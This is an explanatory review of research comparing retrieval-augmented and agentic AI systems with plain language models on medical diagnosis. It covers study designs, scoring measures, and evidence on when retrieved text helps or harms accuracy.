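# Do retrieval-augmented AI agents diagnose better than plain language models, and what is a fair comparison?

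## What is being compared, and how is a diagnosis scored?

Medical diagnosis means identifying the disease that explains a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Earlier diagnostic programs were mostly statistical classifiers, each trained for one narrow task. Much of the field has since turned to large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. These models can take a case written in ordinary prose and return the name of a disease.

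A language model can diagnose a case from memory. Developers can also give the model medical text or past cases before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or train it as a retrieval agent that runs its own searches over several steps. They hope that looking things up will fill gaps in the model's knowledge and reduce hallucination, meaning output that is plausible but false. It is hard to tell from published results whether it does, because a system that searches may also use a stronger model or have extra training, and it nearly always does more computation per case.

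### Models, prompts and retrievers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model adds one of these tokens to the text, then repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers set by training. When given a description of a patient, the model names a disease without consulting any record, because its weights make that name likely to come next.

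The prompt is the text given to the model. In their review of the field, *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) list its four usual parts: an instruction, some context, the input data (here, the case) and an indication of what the output should look like.

In an invented case, a 38-year-old woman has felt tired for four months and has lost six kilograms. She gets dizzy when she stands up, craves salty food, and has darkened skin in the creases of her palms. Her blood sodium is low and her potassium is high. The correct diagnosis is Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little hormone.

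A corpus is the collection that a system can search. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) used four corpora, including one of 16.2 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and one of 125,847 short passages from 18 textbooks. A corpus can also contain records of past patients with their confirmed diagnoses.

The retriever is the program that picks documents from the corpus. A keyword retriever such as BM25 scores each document by the query words it contains. Each repeat of a word adds less to the score, and long documents are scored lower. This method can miss a relevant textbook passage in the woman's case, because she is "dizzy when she stands up" and the textbook uses the term "postural hypotension". An embedding retriever avoids this problem by turning the query and every document into lists of numbers, with similar lists for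 texts of similar meaning, and returning the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. MedCPT, a common biomedical embedding retriever, was trained on PubMed search logs.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also combined the two. Their hybrid scores a document 1/(60 + *r*) for its rank *r* in each list and adds the two scores. A document ranked first in one list and fourth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/64, or about 0.032, roughly twice what it would score if it ranked first in one list and were missing from the other.

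### The conditions, on one case

In direct inference, the model gets the woman's description and an instruction to name the most likely diseases. Suppose it answers depression first and Addison's disease second. The strength of this baseline can depend on whether the prompt asks for chain-of-thought, which is written-out reasoning before the answer. The main example below is Deep-DxSearch, a retrieval agent for diagnosis. The revised version of its paper, *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), used no chain-of-thought in its direct-inference baseline. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), an early comparison of medical RAG systems, used chain-of-thought for every model.

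Prompted retrieval adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. In the plain form that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested, the retriever fetches five documents, the software puts them before the question, and the model answers once. For the woman, those five might include a chapter on adrenal failure, or they might all be about tiredness. In the more elaborate form that Zheng and colleagues call training-free RAG, a model without the agent's training gets the same instructions and search tools as the finished agent and can use them freely. Both forms are called RAG, though the first searches once and the second may search many times.

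Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights instead. The developer collects cases with known diagnoses and adjusts the weights until the recorded diagnosis becomes more probable after each description. If enough of those patients had Addison's disease and darkened palms, the model may now rank Addison's first for our woman without looking anything up. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on their training cases and on cases from the patient database that their agent searches. This makes the fine-tuned model a demanding baseline, because it has already been trained on past patients that the agent can retrieve.

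In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a training case several times without a worked answer to copy. A program gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For a retrieval agent, an attempt is the whole run of searches, notes and final answer. In target-only reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final diagnosis. *Search-R1* (2025), a method for training models to use a search engine, works this way. For example, one attempt at the woman's case might search for "fatigue" twice, find nothing useful and guess Addison's disease. Another might search for salt craving with darkened skin, find a past patient with the disease and name it. Both attempts get the same reward because they give the same diagnosis. The label "target-only" can mislead, because in Zheng and colleagues' study this agent has the same corpus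 and search tools as the full system.

A process reward separates the two attempts. In Deep-DxSearch, fetching a past patient with the correct diagnosis adds 0.5, and each search of the patient records subtracts 0.1, up to a total of 0.3. An attempt that finds an Addison's patient on its second search therefore scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the search, provided that the second query changed at least two of the symptoms. An attempt with two fruitless searches scores −0.2. The total reward also counts the final diagnosis. Computing the search reward requires the correct answer, so it is used only during training, and at test time neither kind of agent has a score to guide it on a new patient. Designers can also reward an agent for laying out its actions in the required form, and *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes these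 format rewards from rewards for useful retrievals.

Medically adapted models, such as Google's MedGemma, are general models trained further on medicine. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routes as more next-token training on medical text, then fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on medical questions. Such a model may know more about adrenal disease than the original model did, but it still answers the woman's case from memory unless someone attaches a retriever.

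| Condition | Weights | Information at diagnosis | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct inference | Base model, unchanged | Case description | One |
| Prompted retrieval | Base model, unchanged | Case description and fetched text | One search, or several if the prompt allows |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Changed by cases with known diagnoses | Case description | One |
| Target-only reinforcement learning | Changed by reward for the diagnosis | Case description and fetched text | Several |
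| Reinforcement learning with process rewards | Changed by reward for the diagnosis and the searches | Case description and fetched text | Several |
| Medically adapted model | Changed by medical text or questions | Case description | One |

Some pairs of rows differ in only one column. Comparing direct inference with fine-tuning isolates a change of weights, as does comparing Zheng and colleagues' training-free RAG with either trained agent. Zheng and colleagues also compared their finished agent, built on MedGemma, with OpenAI's GPT-4o answering from memory. Those two systems differed in every column (base model, training, information and number of steps), so any of these differences could explain a gap between them.

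### Top-1, top-5 and Hit@k

Diagnostic systems often return a ranked list. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct disease comes first, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first five. An answer that ranks depression first and the correct diagnosis, Addison's disease, second counts as wrong for top-1 and correct for top-5. If a system ranks the correct disease first in two of five cases, second in one and third in another, and leaves it off the list in the last, its top-1 accuracy is 40% and its top-5 accuracy is 80%.

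Retrieval can improve either the top-1 or the top-5 score without changing the other. Moving the correct disease from fourth place to first improves only top-1, while adding the correct disease when the model had not listed it may improve only top-5.

Scoring also has to account for different names for the same disease. "Primary adrenal insufficiency" should count as "Addison's disease", but a program that looks for an exact text match would mark it wrong. Many studies therefore use a second language model to judge the answers, which introduces errors of its own.

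Hit@*k* is the share of cases in which at least one of the first *k* retrieved patients has the correct diagnosis; Zheng and colleagues use *k* = 20. It measures only the search, not the agent's final answer. When the correct diagnosis is Addison's disease, the agent may retrieve a patient who has it and still answer depression. It can also answer correctly without retrieving such a patient.

All of these numbers depend on where the test cases come from. An in-distribution test uses cases from the same sources as the training cases, and an out-of-distribution test uses cases from sources not used in training. Zheng and colleagues split the cases from five sources three to one between training and testing, and kept two further collections, Mendeley and Xinhua-Rare, for testing only. The distinction matters most for trained systems, which can learn one hospital's mix of diseases or writing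 style along with the medicine. It also matters for retrieval, because the patient records that Zheng and colleagues' system searches come largely from the same five sources. On an in-distribution test, the retriever is therefore searching records of patients very similar to the test patients.

### Exam questions and open-ended diagnosis

Many of the best-known results on medical language models come from multiple-choice exams such as MedQA, which draws on the United States licensing examination. As an exam question, the woman's case would end with four options, perhaps depression, an overactive thyroid, anorexia nervosa and Addison's disease. A doctor seeing her would have to think of Addison's disease unprompted, but the model only has to recognise it in the list or rule out the other three.

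*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,035 diagnostic cases with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without, and it fell for every model on all five sets of questions. The average fell from 79.7% to 44.3% on one set of dermatology cases, but only from 85.7% to 71.6% on questions from Indian entrance exams. A language model graded the open answers and probably accepted slightly too many, since two physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. The true gap may therefore be wider.

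Removing the answer options lowers scores and also changes how systems rank, which affects comparisons more than a uniform drop would. On MedQA, the general model GPT-OSS-20B outscored MedGemma-27B with options (85.8% to 75.3%) but scored lower without them (58.3% to 64.2%).

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found a larger fall, from 82.3% to 50.9%, for twelve models on 2,576 questions. Lucky guesses explain only part of it, since a model that could answer 50.9% of the questions without options and guessed blindly among four options on the rest would score about 63%. Most of the remaining 19 points presumably come from eliminating wrong options or recognising the right one. But some of the fall occurs because some questions need their options, such as those that ask for the least likely one. The developers of the medical model KMed-31B excluded such questions when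 they converted MedQA to open form (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026). Fang and colleagues' figures are the better guide here because Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions cover treatment and single facts as well as diagnosis.

The two studies found opposite results for medically adapted models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, the two MedGemma models lost more than any others, 40.0 and 37.6 points, and the researchers suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the answer options. In Fang and colleagues' results on MedQA, the two MedGemma models lost the least, about 11 points each. The smaller of these was a newer version, and the studies used different questions and prompts. It is therefore hard to say which result is more typical, and neither supports a general rule about medical training.

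Exams differ from practice in their cases as well as their format. Ren and colleagues built a multiple-choice test from hospital records, so a change in format cannot explain their results. In relative terms, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 17% higher than its base model across eight existing benchmarks and 27% lower on the hospital test. Medical models built on Meta's Llama did outperform their base models on the hospital test. The MedGemma result shows that a gain on exams can reverse on real records, but it is limited evidence about diagnosis because the test asks for medications and procedures instead.

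A retrieved record of a past Addison's patient can help a model in much the same way as an answer option, by showing it the name of the disease. A multiple-choice question already supplies that name, so a study that finds little benefit from retrieval on such questions may understate how much retrieval could help a doctor who types in a case without answer options.

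## Does retrieval help a model that was never trained to use it?

An early and often repeated answer was yes. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), Xiong and colleagues introduced MIRAGE, a benchmark of five multiple-choice question sets, and MedRAG, a toolkit for attaching retrieval to a model. They tested 41 combinations of corpus, retriever and model, and reported that retrieval raised accuracy by up to 18% over chain-of-thought prompting, though the typical gain was smaller. Most of the models were also large for their time, such as GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

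### A broader test with smaller gains

In June 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues reported a wider comparison with a much less encouraging result. They tested five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from ten datasets, first without retrieval and then with five retrieved documents in its prompt. They ran every pairing of four retrievers with four corpora. The corpora included PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies.

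Seven of the datasets ask for free-text answers. The researchers scored these mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. The largest average gain for any model across the seven datasets was 1.18 points out of 100, when PubMed abstracts raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 13.06 to 14.24. The exception was BioASQ, a set of expert questions grounded in PubMed papers, where the same abstracts took that model from 21.65 to 27.43. A correct answer in different words scores badly on ROUGE-L, so the small average gains are weak evidence of how much retrieval affects medical correctness.

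The other three datasets are exam questions with answer options, where scoring is simple. Here retrieval usually did harm.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with retrieval (worst and best corpus) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6% and 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7% and 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 77.3% and 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 82.3% and 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.0% and 84.9% |

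Retrieval lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and corpus. It raised accuracy in the other two, both with Llama-3.1-70B, by 0.5 and 0.1 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues summarise their results as small, inconsistent improvements, typically within 1 to 2 points, but that summary is too favourable for the exam questions, where Mistral-7B lost up to 7.1 points.

The scores from memory are surprisingly high, however. Llama-3.1-8B got 83.8% on MedQA without retrieval. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.5% on the same 1,273 questions for Med42, a medically adapted Llama 3 model of the same size. The 28-point gap is hard to explain by the models alone. The prompts or the scoring probably differed too, so the exact size of the losses is somewhat uncertain.

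Sultana and colleagues also found that retrieval helped Med42 less when the model could reason before answering. When it had to answer at once, textbook passages raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 60.5%. When it could write out its reasoning first, it scored 59.7% without retrieval, and the best retrieval set-up added only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A simpler set-up, which neither rewrote the query nor re-ranked the passages, lowered the score with reasoning to 57.1%.

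A researcher who tested only immediate answers would conclude that retrieval adds five points. Even that estimate is somewhat high, because the 60.5% is the best result from many configurations scored on the same questions. Retrieval with immediate answers was faster, however, taking 14 minutes for the whole test, compared with 53 minutes for written reasoning without passages.

### Is weak use of evidence the bottleneck?

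Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the main problem is the models' limited ability to use what the retriever finds. They tested this on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a set of research questions answered yes, no or maybe. They chose questions for which a language model judged that all four retrievers had found enough information to answer correctly, so poor retrieval would be unlikely to explain any failure to improve.

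The effect of retrieval varied widely by model. With documents from BM25, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% to 66%, Llama-3.1-8B from 41% to 58%, and Mistral-7B from 46% to 51%. The two Qwen models each fell by three points, a difference of three answers out of 100 that could easily be chance.

These results support the explanation for the Qwen models but count against it for the Llama models. Llama-3.1-70B can use a relevant passage, so its flat exam scores must have some other cause. Perhaps the five retrieved documents often did not address the exam question or repeated what the model had already learned in training. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not report how often the documents retrieved for exam questions were relevant, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not directly measure whether a model used its evidence.

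They then mixed 20 unrelated documents in with the retrieved ones. Every model did worse than it had from memory, whichever retriever supplied the useful documents, and Llama-3.1-70B with BM25 dropped from 66% to 26%. Twenty irrelevant documents is a harsh test for a system that normally reads five, but the result shows that a model can use a good passage on its own and fail to use it when it is mixed with irrelevant ones. An inability to use evidence therefore doesn't fully explain the problem, at least for the Llama models.

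The study is also limited to a single search per question, with no reranking and no proprietary models. None of its ten datasets requires an open-ended diagnosis of a patient.

### Studies that found larger gains

The broadest positive result comes from radiology. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 104 text-only questions, using each model as its own control. Average accuracy was 67% without retrieval, 69% with a single round of retrieval and 75% with their multi-step method.

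In the multi-step method, Mistral Large, a 123-billion-parameter model, extracts the key concepts from the question. The software then searches Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, separately for evidence on each answer option, refining its queries where needed. GPT-4o-mini writes a report of the evidence for and against each option. The model under test receives the report with the question and picks an answer.

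The tested model did none of the searching, and it got help from two other models as well as from Radiopaedia. This matters most for the smallest models, such as Ministral-8B, which rose from 47% to 66%. Part of that gain may come from reading an analysis by a more capable model. A fairer control would have given Ministral-8B a report that the same two models wrote without retrieval. The method also needs answer options to investigate, which open-ended cases don't have.

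Still, there is good reason to think the retrieved evidence itself mattered. A radiologist judged the retrieved material fully relevant for 48 of the 104 questions, and average accuracy on those rose from 68% to 81%. The published averages imply a rise of only about three or four points on the other 56. A radiologist also answered more questions correctly after reading the same reports.

Larger models gained less from retrieval. The seven smallest models improved by about 11 points on average and the six largest by about 3, a gain that was not statistically significant. Retrieval may still help large models. DeepSeek-V3 went from 76% to 86% and GPT-5 from 82% to 88%, but neither gain was statistically significant, because 104 questions are too few to detect gains of that size reliably. On a second set of 65 board-exam questions, the average over all 25 models rose from 81% to 88%.

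Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a cleaner design. They wrote 50 questions about the German guideline for oral cavity cancer and gave them to five models, with and without passages from that guideline. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition produced them. Retrieval added 0.64 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The gain was 0.94 for Mistral Small and 0.86 for Qwen3. The smaller gains for DeepSeek (0.36) and GPT-5 (0.30) were not statistically significant.

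Retrieval reduced false statements more than it improved grades. The share of answers containing a false statement fell from 42% to 4% on average, and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5. A strong model that already scores near the top of the accuracy scale may therefore gain little on that scale from retrieval but still make fewer false statements.

This is good evidence that models can use relevant passages without being trained to, but it is weak evidence about diagnosis. Only five of the 50 questions were patient cases, and 39 asked for facts or recommendations from the guideline. The correct answers came from the same document that the models could search. The conditions were also close to ideal, since the five passages given to the model covered 92% of the reference material.

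That last figure may explain why small models gained the most here but lost the most in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' exam tests. A model that knows less has more to gain from the right passage, but may also be easier to mislead with the wrong one. Vollmer and colleagues searched one guideline that contained the answers and reranked the passages before use, whereas Nourbakhsh and colleagues searched large general collections and used the top five documents without reranking them.

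Two other studies are closer to diagnosis, though neither shows a large effect. In *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2026) tested five models on ten rheumatology cases, with and without passages from treatment guidelines. They scored diagnoses with F1, which combines the share of proposed diagnoses that were correct with the share of correct diagnoses that the model proposed. Mixtral, which they class as a small model, scored 72% with retrieval, while Nemotron-70B scored 71% without it.

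The design includes a same-model control, but the headline comparison is between different models, so it can't show how much retrieval contributed to Mixtral's score. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had only ten cases, and a one-point difference on ten patients is no evidence that either model is better.

Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, used 1,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American patient records. Their corpus was a single document listing the normal ranges of laboratory tests, chosen because models had often missed conditions that a doctor can read off a blood result, such as anaemia. GPT-4o found 91.7% of the recorded diagnoses without the document and 92.5% with it.

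A gain of 0.8 points is small, and it was statistically significant only when the language model that graded the answers also received the normal ranges. The significance test treated three runs on the same 1,000 patients as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The measure also counted only correct diagnoses, with no penalty for wrong ones. The most plausible benefit is limited to abnormal concentrations of salts in the blood, where GPT-4o caught 163 of 228 cases with the document and 146 of 226 without it (P = 0.058).

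Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of retrieval in biomedical applications that found a pooled effect of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). The interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with an odds ratio. If it is one, retrieval would raise a model from 67% to about 73%, close to the radiology result. But the average covers biomedical tasks in general, and the studies above differ too much in task and corpus for one number to predict how retrieval would affect diagnosis.

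### Agents that are prompted but not trained

The largest reported gains come from systems that search repeatedly and check their own conclusions, without changing the model's weights. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a leading example, DeepRare, which is built around an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default.

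DeepRare first converts the patient's description into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of symptoms and signs. It then searches the web for medical documents and a database for similar past patients, while specialised diagnostic programs suggest candidate diseases. The language model uses these results to draft a list of diagnoses. Next, the system looks up every disease on the list, and the model reconsiders whether each one fits the patient. If the model rejects them all, the system starts again with another search.

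Zhao and colleagues report an average top-1 accuracy of 57.2% for DeepRare, against 33.4% for the next best method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Those two systems differ in model as well as tools. The researchers also ran each base model alone on five public datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.1% alone to 54.7% inside DeepRare, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 27.0% to 56.9%. These gains of nearly 30 points, with the model held fixed, are far larger than any in the exam studies.

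The same-model control shows that the tools and workflow together made the difference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Inside DeepRare, the model also gets suggestions from dedicated diagnostic software, several rounds of computation and an instruction to check its work. Plain web search seems to explain little of the difference, since a rival system that gave a DeepSeek model live internet search averaged at most 33.4%, the runner-up's score.

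Retrieving past patients' cases appears to help much more. On LIRICAL, a set of 370 rare-disease cases from published papers, DeepRare's top-1 accuracy was 39.5% without its database of solved cases and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it, according to figures collected in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026). In their own tests of the separate components, Zhao and colleagues also found that retrieving similar patients helps most where the database holds good matches. Where it doesn't, medical documents and self-checking contribute more.

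*RareAgents* (2024), an earlier prompted system in which several copies of a model act as a team of specialists, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Removing its medical tools lowered top-1 accuracy by 3.3% in one version and 6.6% in another, and removing its long-term memory lowered it more.

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to separating access to information from instructions on how to use it. Their system, liteOdyssey, provides public databases on genes and diseases, a literature search and a written eight-phase diagnostic procedure to a model with no additional training. To write the procedure, they ran the system on 50 cases with known diagnoses, had a second model criticise the failures, and let clinicians decide which corrections to keep. The model's weights did not change, but the system still learned indirectly from these labelled cases.

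They then tested GPT-5.4 in four conditions, each adding something to the one before. The cases came from LIRICAL and from PhenoPacket Store, another public collection. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

| Condition | LIRICAL (370 cases) | PhenoPacket Store, diseases with no link to a standard catalogue (150 cases) | PhenoPacket Store, wider sample (573 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic prompt, no sources | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
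| Improved prompt, no sources | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Improved prompt with public sources | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Full system with written procedure | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

A better prompt alone barely changed accuracy. Adding sources then raised it by 8, 26 and 39 points on the three sets. This is the clearest evidence here that looking things up can help a recent model make open-ended diagnoses, and the gain was far larger where the model did poorly without sources. The scoring method explains only a small part of the gain. The table counts an answer as correct only if its catalogue number matches, which could penalise a model with no catalogue to consult, but a more lenient grader still gave the basic prompt only 10.7% on the middle set.

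Nguyen and colleagues emphasize the written procedure, which added a further 11, 30 and 8 points. They describe this as the largest gain of any step, which is true on two of the sets, but on the wider PhenoPacket sample access to sources added five times as much as the procedure. The sources also came out of the same development process, so an arbitrary selection of databases might have helped less.

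The procedure also worked with other models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 57.6% on LIRICAL with the full system. Qwen3.6-35B, a small open-weight model, reached 57.2% on PhenoPacket Store, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%, but only 40.3% on LIRICAL, and it sometimes got stuck in loops and failed to finish. The newest models in any of these diagnostic tests are Qwen3.6-35B and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, which also improved with the full system.

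The gains were smaller for hospital patients than for published cases. The researchers adapted the procedure for the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose ordinary medical workup has not led to a diagnosis, and ran it with GPT-5.3 on 515 patients whom the network had since diagnosed. Top-1 accuracy rose from 16.7% to 20.4%, and top-5 accuracy from 25.6% to 31.8%. The improvement was about the same among the 465 patients whose cases were not used to adapt the procedure. Physicians also graded a sample of the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Based on their grades, weighted to the whole group, the full system named the exact diagnosis for 31.8% of patients, against 26.6% for GPT-5.3 alone.

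## Why can retrieved text make a diagnosis worse, and can that be repaired?

Retrieval can lower accuracy because the search returns the wrong text or the model handles the right text badly, and readers can't tell which happened from the final score alone. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, therefore had medical experts trace the evidence by hand from the search results to the finished answer. The figures below come from the paper's December 2026 revision.

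The researchers used 100 patient questions from an online consultation service and 100 practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once without retrieval and once with 16 retrieved passages, producing 800 answers. The researchers chose a typical retrieval setup, based on a survey of 35 published studies. The retriever, MedCPT, used each question as written to search PubMed, textbooks, clinical guidelines, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a medical reference work. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then made 80,482 judgments.

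They judged passages and answers against "must-have statements", single facts that an adequate answer has to contain. For example, if a patient asks what a negative hepatitis A antibody test means, the answer must say that it indicates no recent infection, while how long the antibodies stay detectable is useful but optional. A passage counted as relevant only if it at least partly supported a must-have statement, so a passage about the right disease could still be irrelevant.

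Doctors had already marked the must-have statements for the patients' questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o selected them from an expert's written explanation. A medical student independently labelled 293 statements and agreed with GPT-4o on 80.9% of them, so the standard for the exam questions is less certain.

### Where the evidence goes missing

On average, only three to four of the 16 passages per question (21.8%) were relevant. For 31% of the questions, no passages were relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements.

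Kim and colleagues point out that a retriever like MedCPT ranks passages by their similarity to the question, but the text that states the facts needed to answer it may not resemble the question. For example, the woman with Addison's disease complains of tiredness and dizziness. A passage explaining that failing adrenal glands cause both darkened skin and high potassium would help most, but a search on her description may rank it below many passages about tiredness.

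The models left out more evidence when they chose what to cite. Both had received passages covering 40.7% of the must-have statements, but the passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% and those Llama-3.1-8B cited covered 22.1%. For both models, fewer than half of the cited passages were relevant. These figures are only a rough guide to what the models used, since a model can draw on a passage without citing it.

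The answers also got worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and the average share of must-have statements covered fell by up to 5.3 points. The experts did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval, but they agreed only moderately about which statements were factual (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

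In one of these errors, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study of how the body processes the drug, which used a 400 mg dose but did not examine its safety. The study was real and on topic, so a reader who glanced at the reference would probably not have noticed the problem.

Retrieval also made the models leave things out. Among the must-have statements for which the search found no evidence, Llama-3.1-8B covered 46.7% from memory but only 39.4% with the retrieved passages. GPT-4o's coverage fell less, from 58.1% to 56.4%. Llama-3.1-8B was omitting facts it could state unaided, perhaps because it was following the passages. Similarly, a model that would have suggested Addison's disease unprompted might not mention it after reading 16 passages about common causes of tiredness.

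That comparison is fairly strong evidence because it uses the same facts with and without retrieval. Kim and colleagues also found that statements citing irrelevant passages were less often factual. This is weaker evidence that the passages caused the errors, because a hard question could lead to both a poor search and a wrong answer.

Relevant passages can still mislead a model if they are wrong or inconsistent. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) found that five models gave worse answers when the retrieved documents contradicted one another. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Retrieval helped every model, but every model also followed faulty evidence.

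### Two repairs and their effects

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the search and the choice of passages separately. To fix the search, they used rationale-guided query reformulation, in which the model first answers the question without retrieved text, and that answer and its reasoning become the search query. If the model's draft answer for the tired woman mentions adrenal failure, the query will include the word "adrenal", which her own description did not.

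The second repair is an evidence filter, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the experts' relevance judgments. It reads the top 256 passages, discards those it classifies as irrelevant and passes at most 32 to the answering model. If it keeps none, that model answers without retrieved text. The filter still makes many mistakes. Its F1 score against the experts' judgments was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o without such training.

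The researchers call the combination enhanced RAG and the original set-up conventional RAG. They tested both on new questions and cases, comparing them with the same models answering from memory. On 2,374 questions from five exam-style benchmarks, enhanced RAG raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 6.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 8.6) and Llama-3.1-70B's by 2.6 (1.0 to 4.2). GPT-4o's gain of 0.5 points (−0.8 to 1.9) could be due to chance. Conventional RAG added 2.1 points or less for each model.

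The next test used 1,278 Clinical Challenges from the JAMA medical journals. These are published cases that ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, with four answer options. Conventional RAG improved none of the models here. Enhanced RAG added 5.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B (2.0 to 7.9), 3.5 for Llama-3.1-70B (0.8 to 6.3) and 2.0 for GPT-4o (0.1 to 3.9).

The third test is the closest to real diagnosis. The researchers took 2,019 dermatology consultations from two hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System, removed the doctor's assessment from each note, and had the two Llama models list possible diagnoses without answer options. They included only patients whose skin had been photographed, though the models saw no photographs. A language model compared the answers with the recorded diagnoses.

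Enhanced RAG raised Llama-3.1-8B's top-1 accuracy from about 44% to 54.7%, a gain of 10.5 points (P < 0.001). Conventional RAG alone added 8.2 points, so most of the gain did not depend on the repairs. For Llama-3.1-70B, conventional RAG made no clear difference, while enhanced RAG raised top-1 accuracy by 5.3 points (3.2 to 7.3) to 64.0%. The share of recorded diagnoses that appeared among the larger model's first five answers rose by only 1.0 point (−0.1 to 2.1), so enhanced RAG mostly moved a correct diagnosis up to first place and rarely added a missing one.

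Two dermatology residents also rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers for 40 of these patients without knowing which method had produced them. The model's first three answers included at least one appropriate diagnosis for 85.0% of patients with enhanced RAG, 75.0% with conventional RAG and 72.5% without retrieval. The 10-point gap between the two forms of RAG could be due to chance (interval −2.5 to 25.0). Each method missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 patients, so there was no sign that retrieval reduced the most dangerous errors.

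On the exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.8 points from reformulation alone, 3.9 from filtering alone and 6.6 from both. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4 points from reformulation alone and 2.6 from both. The more capable model seems to have benefited more from better searches than from filtering out bad passages.

The final prompt contains the original question and the passages but not the model's draft, so the extra reasoning can help only by improving the search. A wrong draft can also misdirect the search. In one child's case, the draft's leading diagnosis was parvovirus B19, and the search found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis. The experts examined 27 JAMA cases in detail. The top eight passages included nothing relevant in six of these cases with enhanced RAG and in five with conventional RAG.

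### Why stronger models gain less

Kim and colleagues tested nine models on the exam questions. The table orders them by their accuracy from memory.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Change with conventional RAG | Change with enhanced RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
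| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

The trend is clear, although the order is not perfect. Conventional RAG lowered accuracy for six of the nine models, and the two strongest did best without retrieval. GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 points (−3.9 to −1.3), which is unlikely to be due to chance. On the JAMA cases, its accuracy fell 5.0 points, from 85.4% to 80.4%, and enhanced RAG raised it only to 84.4%.

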